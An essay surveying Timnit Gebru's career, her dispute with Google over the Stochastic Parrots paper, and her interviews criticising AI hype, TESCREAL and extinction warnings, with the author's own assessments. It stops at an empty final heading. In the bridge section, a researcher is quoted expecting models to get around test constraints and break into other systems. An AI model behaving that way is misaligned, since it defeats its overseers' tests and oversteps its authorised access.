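# Timnit Gebru's interviews and podcast appearances on AI risk and hype

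## Who Timnit Gebru is and how she became a public critic of AI companies

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harm that artificial intelligence does to people with little say in how companies build it. She joined Google in 2018 and co-led its Ethical AI team until December 2020, when her employment ended in a public dispute over a research paper. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She has since become one of the best-known critics of AI hype, meaning claims, hopeful or fearful, that go beyond what anyone has shown AI systems can do. In 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award, which Democracy Now! called the "alternative Nobel" in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Her memoir is due in February 2027.

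### From computer vision to algorithmic bias

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, left at 15 when Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war, and reached the United States as a refugee. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford, designed audio circuits at Apple, and returned to Stanford for a doctorate in computer vision, which develops software to interpret images. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long Wired profile by the journalist Simonite (2021), is the fullest account of her career.

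For her thesis, Gebru and her collaborators trained a system on 70,000 labelled cars, used it to identify 22 million cars in Google Street View pictures of 200 American cities, and compared the results with census and crime data. Neighbourhoods with more pickup trucks tended to have more white residents, and those with more vans tended to have more crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones (the program's maker disputed the analysis). Gebru began to wonder whether her own crime data reflected biased policing. In the last chapter of her thesis, she wrote that most work of this kind, including her own, suffered from algorithmic bias.

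Gebru counted six Black people among the 8,500 attendees at the field's main conference in 2016, and she already knew all six. An email list she had started for Black researchers grew into Black in AI, a nonprofit she co-founded, which held its first workshop in 2017.

Gebru became known for a study that began with Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at MIT who had noticed that face-detection software worked less well on Black people. Gebru, who was moving to a research post at Microsoft, advised her on publishing the results. Their joint paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on one narrow task, labeling a photographed face as male or female. The test set was 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type and sex. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned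 men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, on a task where random guessing would be wrong about half the time. The gap was not visible in the services' overall accuracy, which was roughly 88% to 94%.

Press accounts, including TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022), often describe this as a finding about facial recognition. But the study measured how well software guessed gender, not how well it matched a face to a name. The likely cause is that photographs scraped from the web overrepresented men and white and Western people, which would affect both tasks. Microsoft, then Gebru's employer, and IBM issued contrite statements.

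Gebru's remedy drew on her engineering work at Apple, where every component came with a standard sheet of its properties. In "Datasheets for Datasets", she proposed the same for the data that AI systems learn from. Margaret Mitchell, who had founded Google's Ethical AI team, invited her to help lead it. Gebru hesitated because women who had worked there warned her about it, but she joined. She and Mitchell then extended the datasheet idea to finished systems with "model cards", which record where an algorithm works well and where it works poorly, and Google's cloud division adopted them.

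### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020, some 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce text and are now the basis of chatbots. According to Simonite, nobody from Gebru's team was invited. That month Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two decided to write about the models' risks. They drafted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Mitchell, other Google colleagues and one of Bender's graduate students. The paper draws on earlier studies, with no new experiments, to argue against building ever larger models without first considering the drawbacks.

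"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses energy use. It cites an estimate that training BERT, the language model then used in Google's search engine, once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Gebru later told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she and her co-authors had written mostly about "environmental racism", meaning that the people harmed by climate change are often not the people whose languages the models serve.

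Gebru also criticizes the text used to train language models. BERT learned from 3.3 billion words and OpenAI's GPT-3 from almost half a trillion, far too many for anyone to read through. She argues that a team that believes it needs everything on the web is less likely to curate any of it. The web is also not a fair sample of humanity. The training text for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, came from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concluded that "white supremacist and misogynistic, ageist, etc., views are overrepresented" in such collections. Gebru still held this view in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), where she said that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and called Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male."

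The title refers to a third worry. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as stringing words together according to how often they have occurred together, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning and imagine a speaker, because until recently fluent text always came from a person. The paper's most telling example is from 2017, when Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. The translation read smoothly, so nothing in it warned the reader of an error. This is why the list of harms that Quartz quotes from the paper includes "wrongful arrest" alongside stereotyping and extremism.

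Last, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that the race to build larger language models drew researchers away from other work. It said that higher scores on language tests did not show that a model understood language, and that the same money and talent could go into smaller, well-documented data sets. As an example, Gebru said in The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021) that Google had shown little interest in AI that did not need big data sets or that served less profitable purposes, such as reviving languages.

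Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road." Gebru said in a 2022 Associated Press interview, published by Fortune as *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew*, that the paper would probably not have attracted much attention if Google had not fired her.

### The dispute with Google

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, knew about the paper in October 2020 and told Gebru that he would learn from reading it. Simonite writes that the paper passed internal review and then went to a conference. But according to Wikipedia's *Timnit Gebru*, Dean said the authors submitted it without waiting for the review.

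A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru into a video meeting and told her to retract the paper or remove her own and her Google colleagues' names from it by the day after the holiday. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document described the paper as too bleak but proposed no specific edits. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. On Monday, November 30, Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had done as instructed.

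On Tuesday Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team was stable. In the other, sent to a list for women in Google's AI lab, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and dismissed its diversity programmes as a waste of time. The next evening, December 2, one of her staff asked whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia rejecting her conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," Kacholia wrote, citing the message to the women's list as behaviour unfit for a Google manager.

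Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned and that it accepted. The documents that both sides acknowledge support her account more than Google's. She had named a condition under which she would leave, on a date still to be arranged. Google ended her employment immediately and cited her conduct as a reason, which employers don't usually need to do when accepting a resignation. Google's account does have some basis, because she had said in writing that she might leave.

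It is less clear why Google acted. Dean told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication," partly because one section left out newer work on reducing language models' energy use. Google also said that the paper did not take its safeguards against bias into account. Many researchers found this unconvincing, since missing citations are usually just added, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Twelve days after she lost the job, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that she had sought comments from developers of language models and from people likely to disagree. In tweets and interviews, she attributed Google's actions to a mixture of racism, sexism and censorship. But she also told MIT Technology Review that she was still trying to work out what had happened, and that she did not think the paper alone explained it. She described two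 years of "constant fighting," including over whether she could become a manager.

Simonite could not establish who had made the decision. People who followed the affair suggested two motives: the commercial value of language models to search and advertising, and a turf war with teams closer to the products. Google said its managers had not been more open with Gebru about their objections partly because they feared she would spread the feedback around the company. One Google researcher told Simonite that some people avoided Gebru because she readily confronted colleagues. The censorship charge has support from Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher with a different stake in it. He complained internally that company lawyers had toned down the problems described in a separate paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology. His complaint makes it more plausible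 that the subject of Gebru's paper, and not only Gebru herself, was a reason for the decision.

By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential files. She had been running a script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination. Dean later said he was sorry the company had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity."

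### After Google

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that companies would not regulate themselves, that researchers inside them needed whistleblower protection, and that independent research needed funding from outside the military and the technology industry. DAIR opened on the first anniversary of her exit with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, among others. Its first fellow, Raesetja Sefala, who grew up in a South African township, used satellite images to study how apartheid had segregated townships.

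Gebru told The Washington Post that even at Google, she had changed more by publishing papers that outsiders took up than by raising concerns internally. Leaving therefore reduced her influence less than one might expect. She also did not think that a foundation grant made anyone free, since technology billionaires had moved into philanthropy too. She hoped that consulting would let DAIR survive the loss of a funder.

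TIME's 2022 profile shows how Gebru's demands had changed. *Gender Shades* had identified a fault that a company could fix with better data. Now she was asking who builds AI, who benefits and who decides, and she told European lawmakers that the best safeguard was "curbing the power of the companies who develop it." A year later, *Timnit Gebru* (2023), her entry in TIME's first list of influential people in AI, described DAIR's work on the poorly paid workers behind AI systems. In it, she said people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, which she called part of an effort to hide what is going on. The remark is an early form of the argument about responsibility that she develops in podcasts.

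### TESCREAL and existential risk

Profiles are good for recounting events but poor for explaining arguments, which have to fit between the scenes. Simonite could compare Gebru's memory of a meeting with emails, company statements and the accounts of colleagues who did not like her. But two ideas that recur in her interviews need more space than the magazines gave them.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that, they say, drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work as well as people. They are transhumanism (using technology to take people beyond their biological limits), extropianism (an optimistic, libertarian branch of transhumanism from around 1990), singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform everything), cosmism (the hope of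 spreading through space and merging with machines), rationalism (here an online movement for better reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the far future). TIME reports that Gebru and Torres say these ideologies have links to eugenics and incline followers to accept almost any means of making a hoped-for future slightly more likely. Few of the people the label covers would use it for themselves.

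Existential risk is the risk that an event or technology ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The second charge is aimed at arithmetic like that of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized the term. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposed that the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people today. Anyone who accepts that calculation can justify a good deal of present hardship. But people who think AI may well kill everyone now alive can object to it without counting future generations.

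Gebru's doubts about the danger of rogue machines predate her dispute with Google. After a conference in 2015, she wrote in an unpublished article that she feared for the future of AI because of the "homogeneous, one-dimensional group of men" developing it, not because of rogue machines. A year later, she told fellow researchers on Facebook that she was worried about their "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance."

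## What she argues in podcast conversations

Gebru made her fullest case against AI hype in *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an hour-long interview with the technology critic Paris Marx on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The episode came out on 19 January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. She made most of the points in it that she has since made on other shows.

### AI as a brand and AGI as a god

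Marx began by asking Gebru what "artificial intelligence" means, and she said she thinks of it first as a brand. She earned her doctorate at a laboratory called the AI Lab but didn't call herself an AI researcher until the term became fashionable, about ten years before the interview. Her working definition of the field is the attempt to build machines that do more than anyone has programmed into them. It includes computer vision, robotics and language processing, and machine learning is a technique researchers use in all three.

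She blames researchers as well as companies for the confusion, because scientists like to name a field after what they hope to achieve. "Neural network" suggests a brain and "computer vision" suggests sight. "Natural language processing" is an accurate but unglamorous description of the work. She made the same complaint about "AI" in *It's All Marketing*, the first half of a two-part interview on the podcast B The Way Forward. Computer scientists coined the phrase in the 1950s, when there was little to sell, so her complaint applies better to how the term has been used since about 2012 than to its origin.

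AGI bothers her more. She told Marx that she does not know what it is and that "it seems like a God to me." She described it as something that turns out to be a god if built the right way and the devil if built the wrong way. She thinks the people pursuing AGI are the loudest and richest in the field, and that they present whatever they are building as AGI or close to it.

### The responsibility argument

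Gebru cares about these words because they affect who gets blamed. She argued that if a company makes people think its system has its own agency, they focus on the system and forget who built it, who deployed it and who should be regulating it. When something goes wrong, the company can claim that no one could have known how the machine would behave. She counters that an AI system is an artifact, and that talk about what it might want hides both the people who build and deploy it and the people who benefit or get hurt.

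This is a plausible account of where public attention goes, but a weaker account of who is liable, since the law often treats unpredictability as a reason for more responsibility. A tiger's keeper, for example, can't escape liability by saying that nobody knows what a tiger will do. Someone who thinks AI systems may act against their makers' intentions can still blame the makers for releasing them, as many people who worry about rogue AI do. The responsibility argument therefore counts against companies that blame the machine, but it doesn't show that the machines are under control.

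Gebru takes her own standard from engineering. No restaurant, she said, may serve you a dish, tell you that it has some sugar and flour in it, and leave you to work out the rest. She argues that if a company says a data set is too big to check, the company should not use it. At Google she had presented model cards as plain engineering practice, and engineers did not object. But she told Marx that the idea was "super political", because it required a company to spend a year on what it could do in a week, to hire more people, and sometimes to release nothing. Her team also had to work out how its members could be promoted for stopping products.

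### Hidden labour and the Lesan example

Gebru also described the hidden workers behind AI. She said the field relies on data taken from the web and on people who label it for pennies, a practice that spread with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for tiny tasks. She compared their work to content moderation on social media. She also admitted that the Stochastic Parrots paper had discussed how to curate data but not what she now calls the "level of theft". She thinks many companies would decide that the product was not worth making if they had to pay for the data and the labour.

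When Marx asked what the new tools' real effect would be once the excitement passed, Gebru answered that power would move to a few firms. Her example was Lesan, a start-up founded by DAIR fellow Asmelash Teka Hadgu that translates a handful of Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. In 2022 Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a project to translate 200 languages with one model, and a prospective investor told Hadgu that his company was going to die because Meta had solved the problem.

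Gebru said that even if Meta had solved the problem, the money would go to one company in one place and not to people who speak the languages. But Hadgu looked at Meta's data and found that for some languages, with more than 100 million speakers, it was "complete gibberish". Meta's announcement could frighten off Hadgu's investors whether or not it was true, which makes the example better than a general complaint about monopoly.

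Her evidence is still one colleague's account, and he competes with Meta. Gibberish in the data for some languages is not evidence of how well the model translates the others. When she told the story again in February 2026 on Computer Says Maybe, a podcast about technology and politics, it had grown to include several potential investors who had told Lesan and a second group, Ghana NLP, to close. She said people at OpenAI had warned such groups that the company would soon put them out of business and that they would do better to sell it their data. She also said customers had told them to come back when they covered more languages.

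### Regulators and the EU AI Act

Gebru told Marx that legislators were still discussing face recognition while companies were already selling image generators. She compared this to regulating horse carriages after the industry had moved on to cars, paid off the politicians and built the roads. Critics also fall behind, she said, because they spend their time cleaning up and have none left to build anything.

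As an example, Gebru said she had heard that day from people following the EU's AI Act, then a draft, that companies were lobbying for an exception for "general purpose" models like the one behind ChatGPT. Under that exception, she argued, OpenAI could promote its model as a god, add a line telling customers not to use it for anything high-risk, and escape the law. Customers who believed the promotion would be liable instead.

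She had read the draft correctly. In December 2022 the EU's member governments had agreed on a text that exempted makers of general-purpose systems from the high-risk requirements if their instructions excluded, in good faith, all high-risk uses. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, dropped that exemption and included a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had not mentioned. Since August 2025, makers of new models have had to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine model makers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

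She was partly right about liability, though. Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of that high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original maker normally has to help the business comply, unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. So a disclaimer no longer exempts a model's maker from the law, but it can still leave the customer with more of the work. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk duties, due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for most uses. The horse carriage comparison fits the 2021 draft and that delay, but it fits the chapter on general-purpose models less well, since legislators wrote that chapter while the technology was spreading.

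### Lobbying, Gaza and geopolitics

Gebru returned to Marx's show, *Tech Won't Save Us*, in January 2024, a few weeks after EU negotiators had settled the AI Act. The notes to the episode, *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, describe a conversation about a year of hype, how AI companies had shaped regulation, and the industry's relationship to Israel's military campaign in Gaza. They link to the journalist Billy Perrigo's report that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the Act, which supports what Gebru had heard a year earlier. They also link to 972 Magazine's reporting on Israel's use of AI to find more targets in Gaza. Gebru mentioned No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against technology companies' contracts with Israel, and Antony Loewenstein's book *The Palestine Laboratory*.

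Marx and Gebru talked again in March 2025, in the Tech Won't Save Us episode *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era w/ Timnit Gebru*. The episode notes present AI as a "geopolitical football" while the companies' big promises "fail to materialize". AI has advanced well beyond where it was then. The works mentioned include the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label and filter data describe their own workplaces.

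### Her case against AGI

Gebru made her longest argument against the pursuit of AGI in mid-2023, at an online event with Émile Torres that was published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* by the magazine Truthdig. She said TESCREAL interested her mainly because of its link to eugenics, which she had expected to be faint. But after reading an early book on AGI co-edited by Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, and his writing on cosmism, she concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create beings that would succeed humans.

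An idea can have bad origins without being wrong, and Gebru accepts this about statistics. On the podcast Reimagining the Internet that August, she called the field's history "absolutely awful" because eugenicists had founded much of it, but said that its tools were essential and that people could put them to better use. Her case against AGI therefore has to rest on what pursuing it does now.

Gebru calls the belief in a coming AGI a "secular religion" that suits billionaires, because it lets them set out to save humanity without giving up their fortunes or treating their workers better. In her view, a racial discrimination case at Elon Musk's factory seems minor when compared with the far future. She contrasts OpenAI's promise of utopia with the story of a Kenyan worker, which she recalled from a Wall Street Journal article by Karen Hao. He had filtered ChatGPT's outputs for five months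 and said he had lost his family because of the work.

She also sees a cycle in Musk's warnings about AI, and considers him perfectly consistent because he predicts an apocalypse whenever someone else is in control. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk and others warned of catastrophe and then founded OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and, she said, announced his own company the next day. Musk actually registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared and announced it in July, which if anything supports her point.

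Yoshua Bengio is harder for her to explain. He is one of the founders of modern machine learning, she had known him for years, and his brother Samy had been her manager at Google. He had never belonged to the movements she criticizes, but after talking to the physicist Max Tegmark, she said, he was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". Gebru wondered whether scientists like him want to feel important, but that is a guess about motive and doesn't address the reasons he gives.

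Gebru said that AI companies do "mundane day-to-day stuff" that the government agencies already regulating ordinary corporations can regulate too. These agencies could make companies reveal their training data, require consent before a company uses anyone's work, and make it harder to exploit labour. She also thinks people don't need a technical background to take part in the debate. She gave the example of a student who wrote to her after a teacher wrongly accused them of using ChatGPT. The student didn't know how the detection software worked but could still tell that the accusation was unjust.

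Gebru discussed the same cycle in November 2026 on The Nerd Reich, Gil Duran's podcast about the politics of Silicon Valley. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he was so worried about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human and that AI could. Gebru takes this as the kind of fear that only very privileged people have time for. Yet as she reports it, Musk was making the usual distinction between catastrophe and extinction. One can accept that distinction and still think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and the real disagreement is about that likelihood.

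She then said the companies' "coded message" was that you get utopia if they, the good guys, control the machine god, and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She said companies were talking this way more because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public (an IPO) and wanted defence contracts. Then she added that they were now using such talk as "an excuse not to IPO". Both explanations may be true at different times. But if the same talk helps both a company that is going public and one that is putting it off, it is hard to say what a sincere warning would look like, and she did not offer a test.

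Gebru faced little challenge in these conversations. Duran introduced his episode as "the antidote" to AI propaganda, Marx mostly agreed with her, and Torres is her co-author. Ethan Zuckerman, the host of Reimagining the Internet, came closest to challenging her when he asked whether it gave her pause that language models seemed to pick up skills nobody had trained them for, such as adding five-digit numbers. She said she did not trust any of these claims. The most basic rule in machine learning is not to test a system on its training data, and because companies do not reveal that data, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has already seen the test questions. She also cited a 2023 manuscript by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo that questioned the evidence for such sudden abilities. Zuckerman then moved on. The training-data objection is a good one against test scores, but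 it does not apply when a model solves a problem nobody had solved before.

### The technology she wants instead

Gebru told Zuckerman that she would happily see some systems disappear, but that she likes spell checkers, speech transcription and machine translation, provided that the right people build them. She and the historian Eun Seo Jo had proposed that AI developers learn from archivists, who choose what goes into a collection, follow written procedures and don't pretend that the result is neutral. Jo calls this "interventionist" collection, in contrast to the "laissez-faire" habit of taking whatever the web contains.

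In June 2025 she explained the thinking behind this to Navaroli (2025) in *Through to Thriving*, a Tech Policy Press podcast series. "We are living in someone else's imagination," she said, referring to a few rich people who can pay to carry out what they imagine. She had once given a talk about how long it took to get seat belts into cars, but said she would now ask how cars came to dominate. She argued that a bus takes people as they are, including those with a cane or in a wheelchair, while cars require everyone to learn to drive and cities to be rebuilt around them.

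Gebru judges a better internet by whether it would serve her grandmother, who spoke only Tigrinya and could not read or write. DAIR and Whose Knowledge?, a group that studies whose knowledge appears online, first set out to build tools for Wikipedia editors in neglected languages. The researchers then questioned whether Wikipedia suited an oral culture and began to explore what an archive that people could edit by speaking would look like.

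She proposes a federation of small language technology companies, each serving a few languages that its staff know well. A customer who needed Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages could reach them all through a single interface. This would address the concern of customers who told Lesan to come back when it was bigger. She cites as a model Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that built its own speech recognition and refused to license its data to an American company. On Computer Says Maybe, she contrasted it with OpenAI's Whisper, a single large model that transcribes and translates many languages but sometimes invents whole sentences. She said older transcription systems made mistakes but did not invent sentences.

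Small groups still need computers. DAIR was building its own cluster for about $400,000, and Gebru said that renting the same capacity from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year. At those prices, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about ten weeks of full use, excluding electricity and maintenance. But small organisations rarely keep such machines busy all the time, which is presumably why she wants them to share computers.

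She had mixed feelings about DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built a strong language model despite American limits on chip exports. She said it showed that people innovate when they can't buy more hardware, but she wished the company had used that ingenuity to build something other than one more large language model.

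## What she told newspapers, magazines and news programmes

Newspapers and news programmes gave Gebru less time or space than podcasts did, and their reporters mostly asked her about whatever was in the news. In 2022 she complained that reporters were treating language models as magic. Over later interviews she developed a stronger claim, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

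### Magic and the burden of proof

Julia Angwin interviewed Gebru for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), six months before ChatGPT came out. Gebru had criticized a New York Times Magazine article on large language models, and Angwin asked her about it. Gebru answered that researchers with very little money do a lot of work to uncover harms, and then a journalist talks to executives at AI start-ups and the story becomes "look at this magical thing." She said that the press should check Silicon Valley's power, but that articles like this one added to it. Steven Johnson, who wrote the article, replied on Twitter that "taking LLMs seriously is not just 'AI hype.'" Given what the models went on to do, he was right, but her complaint about whom reporters talk to doesn't depend on how good the models are.

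Angwin also asked what oversight she wanted. Gebru brought up her datasheets proposal. A circuit component's datasheet, for example, might list it as suitable for railways but not for life support. But she no longer believed that good proposals were enough, because companies won't pay for the extra staff and time. She said managers also have a reason not to look for bias, because if they find it they have to fix it and may be punished for it, while not knowing gives them "plausible deniability." She imagined a drug company refusing to test for side effects for the same reason. She wanted a law that would make companies prove they had assessed the impact of their products, and said, "I want to slow them down."

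This rule about the burden of proof applies more broadly than she uses it. In November 2026 she told Duran that reporters ask her how she knows magical machine gods don't exist, and that she tells them she isn't the person to ask. That is fair when a company says it has built something superhuman, because whoever makes such a claim should support it. But if a company must prove that its product is safe before releasing it, then people who fear a catastrophe only have to point out that the company can't show it has the risk under control, without proving that a catastrophe is likely.

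### From magic to distraction

The New York Times put a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on its front page in early May 2023, according to Rolling Stone India. Later that month, Hinton and more than 350 other researchers, engineers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Guardian interviewed Gebru between these two events. *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (Pringle, 2023), Fortune's report on the interview, quotes her as saying that the idea of language models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool."

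Up to this point, she was making the responsibility argument from her podcasts. She then added that such talk was "extremely distracting and takes the attention away from real harms." This is a separate argument, about attention rather than blame. A newspaper could fill its front page with stories about extinction while its readers still held OpenAI responsible for everything its models did, and a bank could blame its software for refusing someone a loan even if the newspaper never mentioned extinction.

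Gebru also called the AI boom a "gold rush" and said that humans decide whether any of it should happen. She had just denied that the machines have agency, and she wanted the public to remember its own.

### "Corporate-driven and sloppy"

Scientific American interviewed Gebru for its July 2026 issue, as part of a series on 28 scientists. When Megha Satyanarayana asked her to describe the state of American science, Gebru said that her own field was "corporate-driven and sloppy." She said researchers were neglecting basic practices, such as documenting their work properly and not testing a system on its training data, and that this made their results misleading. She had raised the training-data problem before as a reason to doubt particular claims about language models, but here she described it as a failing of the whole field, which makes hype a problem of bad science as well as bad marketing.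 As in 2020, she called for research funding that does not come from companies or the military. Extinction did not come up in the interview.

She also said she was drawn to computer science because she liked asking how little memory and time a problem needed. In her view, companies had reversed the question by asking what they could do if they pretended to have all the data and chips in the world. "I think you cannot innovate that way," she said. That is too strong, because large language models are themselves an innovation. A fairer claim is that abundant resources remove one reason to look for a cleverer method.

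Her August interview with Democracy Now! was about bias and inequality, the subjects she was known for. In September the heads of the AI companies were again warning the public about catastrophe, and reporters asked her for the opposing view.

### When a bridge collapses

That month WIRED ran an interview with her under a headline that quoted her as saying the talk of doom is "meant to distract us." In 2023 she had said that the talk distracts people. "Meant to" adds that somebody intends it to. Counting articles or hearings could show an effect on attention, but showing intention requires evidence of why executives say what they say. Gebru has also called the belief in a coming AGI a secular religion, and true believers would talk about the apocalypse whether or not it distracted anyone. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026), a report on the interview,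 says more cautiously that stories about extinction "can distract" from present harms and from human accountability.

NeoTeo also reports that she used a bridge to explain why responsibility stays with people. When a bridge collapses, we ask who built it rather than what the bridge wanted, because people designed it, paid for it and opened it to traffic. People also design, pay for and release AI systems, so a company that blames its model for damage has not explained its own decisions.

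The comparison works well for the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. An engineer who skips the load calculations is at fault if the bridge falls, even though they wanted it to stand. A company that releases a chatbot without checking it is in much the same position. The comparison also fits testing, the subject of her datasheets and her drug company example.

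On permits, the bridge comparison describes what Gebru would like to see more than what exists. We can expect to find out who built a bridge because building codes, licences and inspections leave a record of who approved what. AI has much less of this. Kolt (2024), in a law review article, argues that AI labs underinvest in safety, partly because they are racing to build the most capable systems and partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. If so, the builder of an AI system may not pay for the harm it causes, even though we may well find out who built it.

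The comparison is weaker when the makers did not specify what their system does. An engineer can calculate how much each beam will carry, but the developers of a language model choose its training data, its size and what the training rewards, then have to find out by experiment what the model will do. The AI safety researcher David Krueger told Democracy Now! that we should expect models to get around test constraints and break into other systems, given "how primitive our techniques are for controlling it." Engineers can also use a load test to predict fairly well how a structure will handle next year's traffic, whereas testing a chatbot on a thousand questions is a less reliable guide to how it will answer the next million, especially if people start using it for something new.

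Bridges have surprised their makers too. In 1940, four months after it opened, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted itself apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had not understood how wind could affect such a light, flexible deck. People did ask who had built it, but investigators found that the design had followed accepted practice, and engineers began to test models of long bridges in wind tunnels. So it still makes sense to ask who built something that behaves unexpectedly, but the answer may be that the whole profession knew too little. Krueger thinks this is the case with AI ("We just don't know how to build it safely"), and for someone who agrees with him, it makes sense to stop building it until we do know.

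People also ask who built a bridge after it collapses. That is good enough for bridges, because the inquiry makes the next one safer. But an inquiry would be impossible if a disaster left nobody to hold it, so anyone who takes extinction seriously has to care more about permits than blame. Gebru thinks the extinction claims are overblown, so she has less reason to worry that the question comes after the disaster.

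### The regulatory capture charge

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later, President Trump signed voluntary safety standards at the White House with technology executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes Trump as saying at the signing, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead."

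The Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reported that week that Gebru was one of two women to receive a Right Livelihood Award, along with two women-led organizations. She returned to Democracy Now! on 1 October and said that Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but were instead "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent." She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws." She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests.

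In an interview published in October, Gebru told the Chinese news site The Paper that when a company tells the government its model is frighteningly powerful, it is also saying that it doesn't want its rivals to have such a model (澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, 2026). She said the same executives who sound the alarm work with the American military, and that they really want the government not to put regulatory obstacles in their way. She called the White House signing a performance and said the public should fear the lack of real regulation rather than an invented existential risk.

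The charge that companies want to keep out rivals needs different evidence from the charge that they want to be left alone. A company trying to keep out rivals asks for strict rules, such as expensive licences, that only large companies can meet, while one that wants to be left alone asks for no binding rules. The White House standards fit the second charge because they are voluntary, but they offer little support for the first, since a voluntary standard keeps nobody out. Warnings of extinction fit the second charge poorly, because they give legislators a reason to step in. Gebru would answer that the companies offered to police themselves and the government accepted. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also looks at both companies and government, mapping "industry interference" together with "government complicity."

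The philosopher Shannon Vallor's testimony to the US Senate (2023) supports Gebru's point about existing law. Vallor said that AI sometimes goes ungoverned because nobody has written the necessary rules, but more often because nobody uses or reliably enforces the ones that already apply. This counters the claim that existing law doesn't cover AI, but it also means that liability under existing law won't do much until somebody enforces it. Gebru asked for a new law on impact assessments in 2022, and she still seems to need one, since liability applies after harm has happened and she wants companies to test their products before release.

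### Who answers for a model's mistakes

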